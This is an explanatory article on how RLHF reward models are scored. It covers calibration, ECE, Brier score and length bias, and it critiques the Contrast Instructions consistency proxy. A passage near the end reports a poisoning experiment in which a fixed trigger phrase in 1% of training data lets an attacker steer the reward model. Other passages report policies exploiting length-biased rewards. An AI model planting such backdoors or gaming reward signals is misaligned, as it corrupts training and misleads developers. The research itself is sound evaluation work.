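# Reward model consistency as a proxy for agreement with human preferences

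## How reward models are scored and compared with human judgement

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train their language models, since a training run produces far more answers than people could read. The scores are useful only to the extent that they match human judgement, and checking this means collecting more human judgements, which takes time and money. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cheaper test, which checks whether a reward model can match answers to their own prompts and uses that consistency as a measure of the model's quality. Other researchers use "consistency" for other properties, and there are at least four common ways to measure agreement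 with people, so judging the proposal first requires distinguishing these properties and measures.

### From human choices to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this training method, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, people compare or rate a language model's outputs. Then a reward model learns to imitate those judgements. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this role, learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

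*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives figures for these steps. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, and the researchers split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the labeller preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. They then trained the policy on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, which is pushing a policy so hard towards high scores that the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. Developers can also use a reward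 model without training the policy, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N).

The rule that links scores to choices dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the Bradley-Terry model says that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, the difference between the two scores is the score margin, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network so as to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which comes down to minimising the average of

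−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer).

A pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 3 adds 0.05 to the total loss before averaging, while one it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 3.05, so mistakes have most of the influence on training.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed underlying worth, each annotator perceives that worth with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a prediction of 73% means that 73 out of 100 annotators drawn from the population would choose A. Normally distributed biases would give a slightly different curve, so the logistic form is partly a mathematical convenience.

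Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted choice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each reward model can therefore have its own arbitrary constant for each prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is not evidence that people would like the first answer more. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs (those not used in training), calibration and downstream behaviour, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute value.

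The scale of a reward model's scores affects its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities match the rates at which people actually choose, but not its accuracy. Suppose a model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The margin is 1, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is σ(1), or about 73%. If about 73 of 100 people do choose A, the prediction is calibrated. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all rankings, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But the margin is now 10, and σ(10) is 99.995%. The model now predicts that fewer than one person in 20,000 will choose B, when about 27 in 100 do.

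Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because the order is what matters when optimising the policy's answers. This is clearly true for best-of-N, which selects the same answer whatever the scale of the rewards. It is less clear for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, because multiplying the rewards by ten without changing the penalty has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

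### Measuring agreement with people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. It ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. It also treats every label as correct, though labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT study, labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time.

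Agreement rates like these limit how accurate a reward model can be. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time and every pair is equally contested, a reward model that always sides with the majority will match about 84% of single labels. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best achievable figure is 72.6%. A reward model at 70% may therefore have a good deal left to learn or almost nothing, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. The majority can also be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

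Some datasets contain graded ratings instead of choices, and the usual measure for these is a correlation. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, also rated overall quality from 1 to 7. Pearson correlation is high when scores and ratings lie close to a straight line, and rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is high when they put the answers in the same order. If people rate three answers 2, 5 and 6 and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 9, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.76 because the 9 is so far above the other scores. Multiplying the scores by ten changes neither correlation, so neither measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities. Both are also misleading when researchers pool answers to many prompts, because the arbitrary constant for each prompt then affects the result. It is safer to calculate the correlation within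 each prompt and then average.

Calibration needs a measure of its own. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out right. Preference data pose a difficulty here, because annotators typically compare a given pair of answers only once, and a single vote cannot confirm or refute a prediction of 73%. The way round it is to pool pairs with similar predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between predicted probability and observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

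ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) · |observed rate in b − mean prediction in b|.

Errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. The analyst also chooses the bins, and that choice affects the result. In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) regroup a set of rain forecasts from 1920 into ten, five and two bins and get a visibly different picture each time.

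More seriously, ECE does not measure how well predictions distinguish one case from another, a quality statisticians call sharpness or refinement. As *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

The Brier score covers both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes out how it splits in two. If the predictions take K distinct values q_k, each on n_k of the N cases, and the observed rate among those cases is o_k, then

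Brier = (1/N) Σ n_k (q_k − o_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k o_k (1 − o_k).

The first sum measures calibration. The second measures refinement, and it shrinks as the predictions sort cases into groups with nearly certain outcomes. The forecaster who gives the same number every day has a perfect first sum and a poor second one. The drawback of the Brier score is that it combines the two, so a better score may come from better rankings or only from better-scaled probabilities.

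The table below gives these measures for the example pair, assuming 73 of 100 voters choose A. ECE here counts the pair in both orders, A against B and B against A. The last row is the training loss from above.

| Measure | Scores 2.0 and 1.0 | Scores 20 and 10 | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 73% | 73% | 50% (ties broken at random) |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
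| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.58 | 2.70 | 0.69 |

The reward model with inflated scores always picks the popular answer, but its Brier score and training loss are worse than those of a model that gives all the answers the same score.

Poor calibration is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number chosen to fit held-out data. Guo and colleagues found that this was often the most effective way to calibrate ordinary classifiers, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it doesn't change their accuracy. It also leaves a reward model's rankings unchanged. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore differ widely in expected calibration error (ECE), and a developer can lower the ECE of a poor model without correcting any of its rankings.

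### What "consistency" can mean

Shen and colleagues propose a consistency test with two forms. In response consistency, the prompt stays fixed, and its own answer should score higher than the answer to a similar prompt. In instruction consistency, the answer stays fixed, and it should score higher with its own prompt than with a similar one. Instruction consistency is a slightly odd test for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pairs that share a prompt, because it compares scores across prompts. The training loss does not determine those comparisons, since adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

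Paraphrase stability means that a reward model's scores, or at least its rankings, hardly change when someone rewords a prompt or an answer without changing its meaning.

Between-run variance is how much the scores for the same answer differ across reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Here too, constants can distort the comparison, because two models can rank every answer the same way while their scores differ by a constant. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

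Anyone can measure paraphrase stability and between-run variance without collecting new human votes, and the matching test only requires knowing which answer belongs to which prompt. This makes these properties attractive as proxies. Calibration is often grouped with them, but it is itself a comparison with human choices, so measuring it requires collecting those choices. Sun and colleagues use "consistency" in another sense. Their "order consistency" means that a reward model puts answers in the correct order, which is close to accuracy.

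Reward variance is a separate measure of how widely one reward model's scores vary across a policy's different answers to the same prompt. Between-run variance instead compares several reward models' scores for the same answer. Multiplying all scores by ten increases reward variance a hundredfold without changing any ranking.

### Why none of these guarantees agreement

Consider a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Rewording an answer changes nothing, and if every training run ends in the same constant, neither does retraining. It predicts 50% for every pair. When the evaluator counts each pair in both orders, exactly half of the outcomes are wins, so its ECE is zero. It also ranks at chance. (The zero depends on the bookkeeping. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) the preferred item always comes second, and with pairs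 arranged like that the same reward model would have an ECE of 0.5, which is one sign of how awkward ECE is on preference pairs.)

The matching test exposes this reward model because a tie earns no credit. But a reward model that checks only whether an answer is on the topic of its prompt could pass the test perfectly and still rank two on-topic answers at chance. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, both are usually on topic.

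Calibration comes closest to guaranteeing accuracy. A perfectly calibrated reward model's accuracy equals the average probability it gives to the answers it scores higher, so if that average is 73%, it gets 73% of the pairs right. A calibrated model that makes confident predictions is therefore also accurate. But this holds only for the kind of pairs on which someone has checked the calibration, and that check requires human labels, which they could have used to compute the accuracy directly.

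A reward model that scores answers purely by length is more plausible than one that gives every answer the same score, which no developer would ship. The length-based model gives an answer the same score in every run and after any paraphrase that keeps the length. It also consistently makes the mistake of scoring a padded answer above a concise one.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was the preferred one in three datasets. It was in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, where people compared long-form answers to questions, 59.6% on StackExchange, where the labels came from upvotes, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of machine-generated dialogues. Trained reward models matched the labels in 61.5%, 70% and 80% of pairs respectively. Length alone thus accounts for a little under half of a trained reward model's lead over chance.

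The trained networks also tended to score longer answers higher. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the Pearson correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on the StackExchange data and 0.67 on RLCD. When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation dropped to −0.13 and the accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

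Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Against the untrained starting model, these policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on the StackExchange data and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which Singhal and colleagues concede may favour length, so human readers might have been less impressed. Even so, a reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one on a measure widely used at the time.

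Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem when they trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seed. In one example, several of these models gave a good score to a long-winded reply that did not respond to the request. Low variance between runs cannot reveal an error that all the runs share.

Whether these properties go together with human agreement is therefore an empirical question about the reward models people build. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for calibration and accuracy. It reports the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where the reward model has to pick the best of four answers. Well-calibrated reward models tended to have higher overall benchmark scores, and the correlation was strong though imperfect. It was weaker for mathematics and for following precise instructions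 than for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in a calculation ruins the whole answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide there, while safety and relevance come in degrees. A simple rescaling would change the ECE of any of these reward models without changing which of the four answers it picks, so the correlation probably owes more to how developers currently train reward models than to any necessary link between calibration and accuracy.

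## Contrast Instructions: matching answers to similar prompts

Shen and colleagues released their matching test, Contrast Instructions, in September 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Based on their results, they suggest that consistency can stand in for the correlation between a reward model's scores and human judgements. The low scores they report on the test describe the reward models of 2023, but their argument for the proxy is more general, and their own tables give several reasons to doubt that argument.

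### How the test works

Each test item contains two similar prompts and the answer people preferred for each. Shen and colleagues took the items from four existing datasets with human ratings: questions and answers from StackExchange, translations from WMT (a yearly machine translation competition), summaries of news articles from RealSumm, and paraphrases of tweets from a dataset they call Twitter.

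The researchers paired the prompts using SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers kept pairs of prompts with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit makes the prompts easy to confuse, and the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts that mean the same thing. An appendix gives 0.8 to 0.9 as an example of the range, so the exact limits may have varied. The whole procedure is automatic.

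One StackExchange item pairs a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe how inks mix, with a question about the primary colours in additive models, which describe how light mixes. The answers are "cyan, magenta and yellow" for the subtractive question and "red, green and blue" for the additive one. Response consistency measures whether the reward model scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher than "red, green and blue" as an answer to the subtractive question. Instruction consistency measures whether it scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher with the subtractive question than with the additive one.

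Write x₁ and x₂ for the two prompts of an item, y₁ and y₂ for their answers, and r for the score. Over N items,

response consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂)]

instruction consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

Shen and colleagues expected higher scores on response consistency, because training compares answers and never prompts. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores makes the difference between the two measures deeper than that, as some invented scores for the colour item show:

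| | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 3 | 1 |
| Additive question | 5 | 7 |

In each row the right answer scores 2 points higher, so response consistency is perfect. In the columns, "red, green and blue" scores higher with its own question (7 against 1), but "cyan, magenta and yellow" scores higher with the wrong one (5 against 3). Subtracting 4 from both scores in the additive row doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss or any comparison between answers to the same question, but each answer then scores higher with its own question.

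Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, state the general rule that adding a constant c(x) to all the scores for each prompt x changes an instruction comparison by c(x₁) − c(x₂). Unlike training on preference pairs, training on numerical ratings constrains this difference, because the loss penalises any score that is too high or too low. They add that this algebra does not predict how a given network will score mismatched prompts and answers, so the constants may be sensible in practice. Human comparisons across prompts would also constrain the constants. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons would improve the labels too, since the two answers would differ more in quality on average.

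The constants affect instruction consistency but not response consistency. Each item allows two instruction comparisons, one per answer, and their margins add up to the same total as those of the two response comparisons (−2 + 6 and 2 + 2 in the table). If the constants of the two prompts are far apart, one instruction comparison will come out right and the other wrong, however well the reward model matches answers to prompts. The formula counts only one of the two, so the average over many items will be about 50%. An instruction consistency of 50% may therefore mean that a reward model ignores the prompt, or only that its constants are large and arbitrary.

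The items also vary in how clear the right answer is. In one item, both tweets announce that the American football player EJ Manuel is the first quarterback picked in the draft, so a paraphrase of either would also work for the other. A RealSumm item pairs an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm on Staten Island with one about a couple in Devon who had given up hope of having a child. The names alone are enough to match each summary to its article.

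### Scores close to chance

Shen and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each dataset from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. For StackExchange, they instead used the published reward model from StackLLaMA, an open reproduction of the RLHF process. The table gives percentages, and its first row shows pairwise accuracy on each dataset's ordinary test pairs.

| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
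|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Response consistency | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Instruction consistency | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| People, response consistency | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| People, instruction consistency | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |

A single reward model trained on all four datasets did no better, with 53.0% and 48.8%.

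The "people" were three of the authors, who judged 100 randomly chosen items without a search engine and settled each by majority vote. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, much less than the gap of some 30 points. The figures for instruction consistency are a little puzzling, since 82.1% cannot be a share of 100 items. Annotators who could use search engines and translation tools reached 96.3% and 96.1%. GPT-4, asked which of two prompt-answer pairs people would be more likely to prefer, reached 95.5% and 96.0%. Most items therefore have a clear right answer that a general-purpose language model from 2023 could find.

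Surprisingly, a reward model that was 72.1% accurate on RealSumm did slightly worse than chance at telling which of two summaries belongs to an article. Shen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the standard way of training reward models, and the make-up of the training data suggests how this could happen. A reward model trained on pairs of summaries of the same article rarely sees a summary of a different article, so training does little to teach it to check whether a summary matches the article. It can instead learn to favor general qualities that people like, such as fluency or detail. These qualities are of little use on Contrast Instructions, where both answers in a comparison are ones that people preferred for some prompt.

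Shen and colleagues also trained reward models from three smaller language models. Their results, again averaged over the four datasets, allow a first rough check of whether consistency and accuracy go together:

| Starting model | Pairwise accuracy | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 73.5 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
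| GPT-J, 6 billion | 74.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size. Response consistency hardly changes until LLaMA, and instruction consistency falls slightly, so the most accurate of the four reward models ranks last on instruction consistency. However, four models that all score near chance aren't enough to establish a trend in either direction.

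### Two repairs

Shen and colleagues then tried to make reward models more consistent without training them on the test's format. They were wary of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

The first fix, ConvexDA, changes the training data. For each preference pair, a program makes five new versions of the answers by replacing words with synonyms. SimCSE converts the original and the new versions into vectors of 768 numbers, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each vector to a point on a plane. The researchers then draw the convex hull of the points, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them, and replace the original in training with a version at one of the corners. The idea is that the corner versions are the most distinctive, so training on one can provide much of the benefit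 of training on all five.

The second repair, RewardFusion, leaves the reward model alone and changes how it is used. To score an answer, the program searches the training data for combinations of prompt and answer whose similarity to the new one exceeds 0.95. It then averages the scores of the new combination and those it found, weighted by similarity:

fused score = Σ s_i · r_i / Σ s_i.

Here r_i is the score of combination i, and s_i is its similarity to the new combination. The new combination's similarity to itself is 1. If an answer scores 2.0 and the only close match has a similarity of 0.96 and a score of 1.0, the fused score is (2.0 + 0.96) / 1.96, or about 1.5. The averaging smooths out erratic score differences between nearly identical texts.

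Together, ConvexDA and RewardFusion raised response consistency from 53.6% to 57.3% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 54.1%. RewardFusion alone reached 55.6% on response consistency and 53.2% on instruction consistency. ConvexDA alone reached 53.7% on instruction consistency; its response consistency is listed as 56.5% in one appendix table and 55.6% in two others. Even with both methods, the reward models scored about 25 points or more below people.

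ConvexDA lengthens training, according to the appendix of Shen and colleagues' paper, although they say that their repairs do not. On WMT, training with it took 1.54 times as long as standard training when choosing from three versions and 1.8 times as long when choosing from five. Adding all five versions to the training data took 1.89 times as long and gave practically the same consistency (60.0% against 59.9%). The benefit therefore seems to come from the synonyms, while choosing among the versions geometrically saves a little time.

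RewardFusion's performance depends heavily on its similarity threshold. In one test, the reward model's response consistency was 56.4% without averaging, 58.4% with a threshold of 0.95, and 52.2% with a threshold of 0.75. At 0.75, the average includes texts that resemble the answer but should get a different score, and Contrast Instructions consists entirely of pairs with similarities of 0.75 or higher.

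Neither repair trains a reward model to match answers to prompts. ConvexDA trains it to keep the same ranking when the wording changes, which is closer to paraphrase stability, the property that later tests such as reWordBench measure directly. The improvement in matching is modest and indirect. An indirect improvement is better evidence on whether consistency tracks agreement with human preferences than one produced by training on the matching test itself.

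### The case for a proxy

In their discussion, Shen and colleagues briefly argue for using consistency as a proxy. They write that the motivation behind consistency "closely resembles model calibration", because ideally a reward model's scores would be calibrated and would correlate with human preferences. In this sense, they call consistency "a good indicator and proxy measure" for that correlation.

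This reasoning is weak. An ideal reward model would be calibrated, correlate with human ratings and match answers to prompts, but an imperfect one can improve at one of these without improving at the others. The analogy with calibration, which Anthropic's researchers had measured for their preference models in 2022, is also loose, because the matching test uses no predicted probabilities and no human choices between two answers to the same prompt. So the claim depends on Shen and colleagues' evidence, which is a figure with four scatter plots.

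The plots cover Twitter and RealSumm, where each prompt has several answers and each answer has a human rating between 0 and 1. One pair of plots shows the standard reward models' scores against these ratings, and the other shows the scores after both repairs. The Spearman correlations, which appear only inside the plots, rose from 0.456 to 0.597 on what seems to be the Twitter data and from 0.361 to 0.423 on RealSumm. Consistency also rose in both cases.

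These increases are hard to reconcile with the small change in pairwise accuracy. After both repairs, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.4% on Twitter and from 72.1% to 72.5% on RealSumm. If the repairs had much improved the ranking of answers to the same prompt, it should have risen by more than 0.4 points.

Pooling may explain the difference. Each plot appears to combine the answers to all prompts, so the arbitrary constants affect the correlation. Making the constants less erratic would raise both the pooled correlation and instruction consistency without changing the ranking within each prompt. RewardFusion might do this, since it averages scores over similar texts, some of which come from other prompts. This is a conjecture, and correlations calculated within each prompt would settle it. If it is right, the figure shows a link between consistency and human ratings, but the link concerns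 comparisons between prompts, which don't matter when a developer chooses the best of several answers to one prompt.

Shen and colleagues also observe in the plots that the standard reward models' scores scatter more widely, particularly for answers with similar human ratings. They conclude that reward models can easily distinguish a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one, so a test full of such pairs overestimates their quality. In their view, this makes Contrast Instructions a useful addition.

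The first part of this is surely right, though it would be true of almost any imperfect measure. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a small error in either score can reverse their order. Some of the disagreement on close pairs may also come from errors in the human ratings. Supporting the proxy claim requires evidence that more consistent reward models do better on these pairs in particular. Shen and colleagues could have used their ratings to check this by computing accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, but they report only the overall coefficients.

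Contrast Instructions is no substitute for such a check, because its pairs are hard for reward models only in that the prompts look alike. Two answers are close when people find them about equally good and may well disagree about which is better. In the colour example, one answer is clearly wrong. People with access to a search engine got about 96% of items right.

### The effect on the trained policy

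The proposal would be valuable even without a link to human ratings if more consistent reward models produced better policies. Shen and colleagues tested this by training two policies on StackExchange questions, following the StackLLaMA recipe. Both started from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had already learned to imitate StackExchange answers. The first policy trained on scores from the standard reward model. The second trained on scores from a reward model given additional training examples in the Contrast Instructions format, built from the dataset's training split. These examples raised the reward model's response consistency on StackExchange from 50.1% to 60.9% and its instruction consistency from 48.2% to 58.4%.

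Human raters then compared the two policies' answers to 500 test questions. They preferred the second policy's answer for 42.2% of the questions and the first policy's for 31.1%, and were undecided on 26.7%. They also judged each answer separately, accepting it only if it dealt with the question, had no significant error and contained nothing redundant. They accepted 52% of the second policy's answers and 44% of the first's. They also rejected slightly more of the second policy's answers, 28% compared with 26%, because they were unsure about fewer of them.

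The percentages can't come from 500 independent votes, since 31.1% of 500 is 155.5. They must combine the votes of several raters or rest on a different number of questions, which makes the statistical uncertainty hard to judge. With 500 independent votes, chance alone would produce such a lead in the direct comparison less than once in 200 experiments. A second group of three raters, with expertise in computer science, gave similar results, with 43.2% for the second policy and 31.8% for the first.

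MT-Bench is a set of demanding questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for conversations with a follow-up. Both policies were weak, but the improvement extended beyond StackExchange questions.

Human raters also scored three aspects of the answers, with 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure and 100% for yes:

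| Reward model used in training | Relevance | Usefulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| With Contrast Instructions examples | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant (p < 0.01), while the other two scores barely changed. This is strange if better matching improved the policy, because a reward model that has learned to match answers to questions should mainly discourage irrelevant answers. But relevance was already above 92% with the standard reward model, so it had little room to improve.

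Shen and colleagues suggest that the first policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on. In one example, asked whether "lemonade" is a countable noun, the first policy answered that nobody can call a single glass "a lemonade", then gave "a glass of lemonade" as the correct form, and ended by recommending "a lemonade with my meal". The second policy answered that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. The second policy's answers were not consistently better across the paper's examples. When someone asked how to start learning Salesforce, a business software platform, it replied with little more than a link to a beginner's guide, while the first policy suggested learning some programming and recommended a book and a training course.

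The experiment compares only one policy of each kind, and policies trained with the same reward model can differ by chance. Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed. The second group of raters reduces the uncertainty about the ratings, but they judged the same two policies. Finding out how much of the difference is due to consistency would require repeating both kinds of training several times.

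The comparison is also confounded because the second reward model had extra training data as well as higher consistency. The additional examples may have helped in ways the consistency scores don't capture, for instance by making the reward model more sensitive to details of the question. A fairer comparison would have included a standard reward model trained on the same number of extra examples in the ordinary format.

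### The missing link

Between them, the plots and the policy experiment seem to form a chain, in which consistency leads to better agreement with people and so to a better policy. But the plots concern reward models with the two repairs, and the better policy came from a reward model with additional training on the test's format. No reward model went through both experiments:

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with ratings (Twitter, RealSumm) | Trained a policy |
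|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 | 0.456, 0.361 | Yes |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3 | 54.1 | About 76 | 0.597, 0.423 | No |
| With Contrast Instructions examples | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 | Not reported | Yes |

The accuracy in the second row is 75.9% in the 2023 preprint and 76.2% in the conference version, although the four underlying figures in that version average 76.0%. The preprint was also inconsistent about which reward model had trained the better policy. According to the main text, this was the model with additional examples, but according to an appendix, Shen and colleagues had used ConvexDA. The conference version corrects the appendix to match the main text.

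The last row of the table challenges the proxy claim most directly. Additional training on the test's format raised response consistency by 10.6 points and instruction consistency by 13.5, but pairwise accuracy by only 1 point. (The preprint gives the response consistency gain as 11.2, which is the difference from the reward model trained on all four datasets at once.) Accuracy improved on all four datasets, by between 0.6 and 1.3 points, so the two measures at least moved in the same direction. But a developer using consistency to track agreement with people would have expected a far bigger improvement than the human labels show.

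Shen and colleagues argue that if a reward model can become much more consistent without its accuracy changing, then accuracy, the standard evaluation, misses something, and the usual approach to training reward models may need rethinking. The better policy supports their argument, since its reward model was only 0.6 points more accurate on StackExchange than the standard one. An experiment in their appendix also shows that a reward model can have a serious defect that its accuracy doesn't reveal. They altered 1% of the training examples by adding a fixed phrase, such as "That is a good question!", to an answer and labelling that answer as preferred. An attacker could then use the phrase to get the LLaMA-7B reward model to favour a bad answer 88.4% of the time on average. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was still 75.2%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on unaltered data.

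The matching test might not reveal the sabotage. Shen and colleagues did not report consistency scores for the sabotaged reward models, and adding the same phrase to every answer in the test might not change the results. A measure that disagrees with accuracy doesn't necessarily detect the flaws that accuracy misses.

The other reading is that Contrast Instructions measures a different skill, one a reward model can improve at without getting much better at choosing between two relevant answers. This explains why reward models with an accuracy of 75.6% scored near chance on matching, why accuracy rose with the size of the starting model while consistency mostly didn't, and why training on matching helped accuracy so little. Shen and colleagues call the gains from that training "unfair" because the reward model had already been trained on examples of the same kind.

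The two readings are partly compatible. Matching could be a separate skill and still be useful for training a policy, because reinforcement learning produces unusual answers that ordinary test pairs do not include. A policy may learn to give a generic reply that scores well on many questions, and a reward model that checks whether the reply fits the question would score that reply lower. On this view, consistency would be a safety check used alongside accuracy, not a proxy that could replace human comparisons.

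Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later found that information across prompts matters when reward models select training data from a pool of answers to many different prompts. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers, and another learned only the differences. With 1.7 billion parameters, the second version was slightly more accurate within prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version picked the top 30% of all answers, the first version's picks had an average rating 0.118 points higher. As Shen and colleagues suspected, accuracy within prompts misses some useful information, though this information doesn't help in best-of-N, where all the answers share a prompt.

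Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a modern variant of the matching test on published reward models. They rescored answers with wrong prompts, some random and some similar to the right one, and measured how far the scores fell. They then compared nine models on the selection task, this time using 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. Although this task depends on comparisons across prompts, the model with the largest drop for wrong prompts did not make the best selection. Neither did the model with the highest accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench. Both fell short of the best by between 0.04 and 0.09 rating points. Nine models are too few to rule out a weaker relationship between sensitivity to wrong prompts and selection quality.

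## Anthropic's 2022 preference models: calibration against human choices

Shen and colleagues defended their consistency test by comparing it to calibration. A year earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had argued for trusting calibrated scores in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested whether the scores of their reward models, which they call preference models, predicted how often people would choose one answer over another. The predictions were good on ordinary test pairs but much less reliable for policies trained to score highly. The people whose choices the predictions matched also often disagreed with the researchers.

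### Accuracy against score margin

Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's language models, saw two possible answers at each turn and chose one. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the worse of the pair. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the calibration study, Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of the data for testing instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics.

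They then plotted the reward model's accuracy against the score margin between the higher-scored and the lower-scored answer. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are right, accuracy at a margin of m should be

1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

which is 50% at a margin of 0, 62% at 0.5, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. A reward model whose accuracy lies below this curve is overconfident, and one whose accuracy lies above it is under-confident.

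Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning people chose the higher-scored answer a little more often than the margin implied. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 would probably correct most of this. Bai and colleagues report no ECE, so these findings rest on how close the lines look in a plot.

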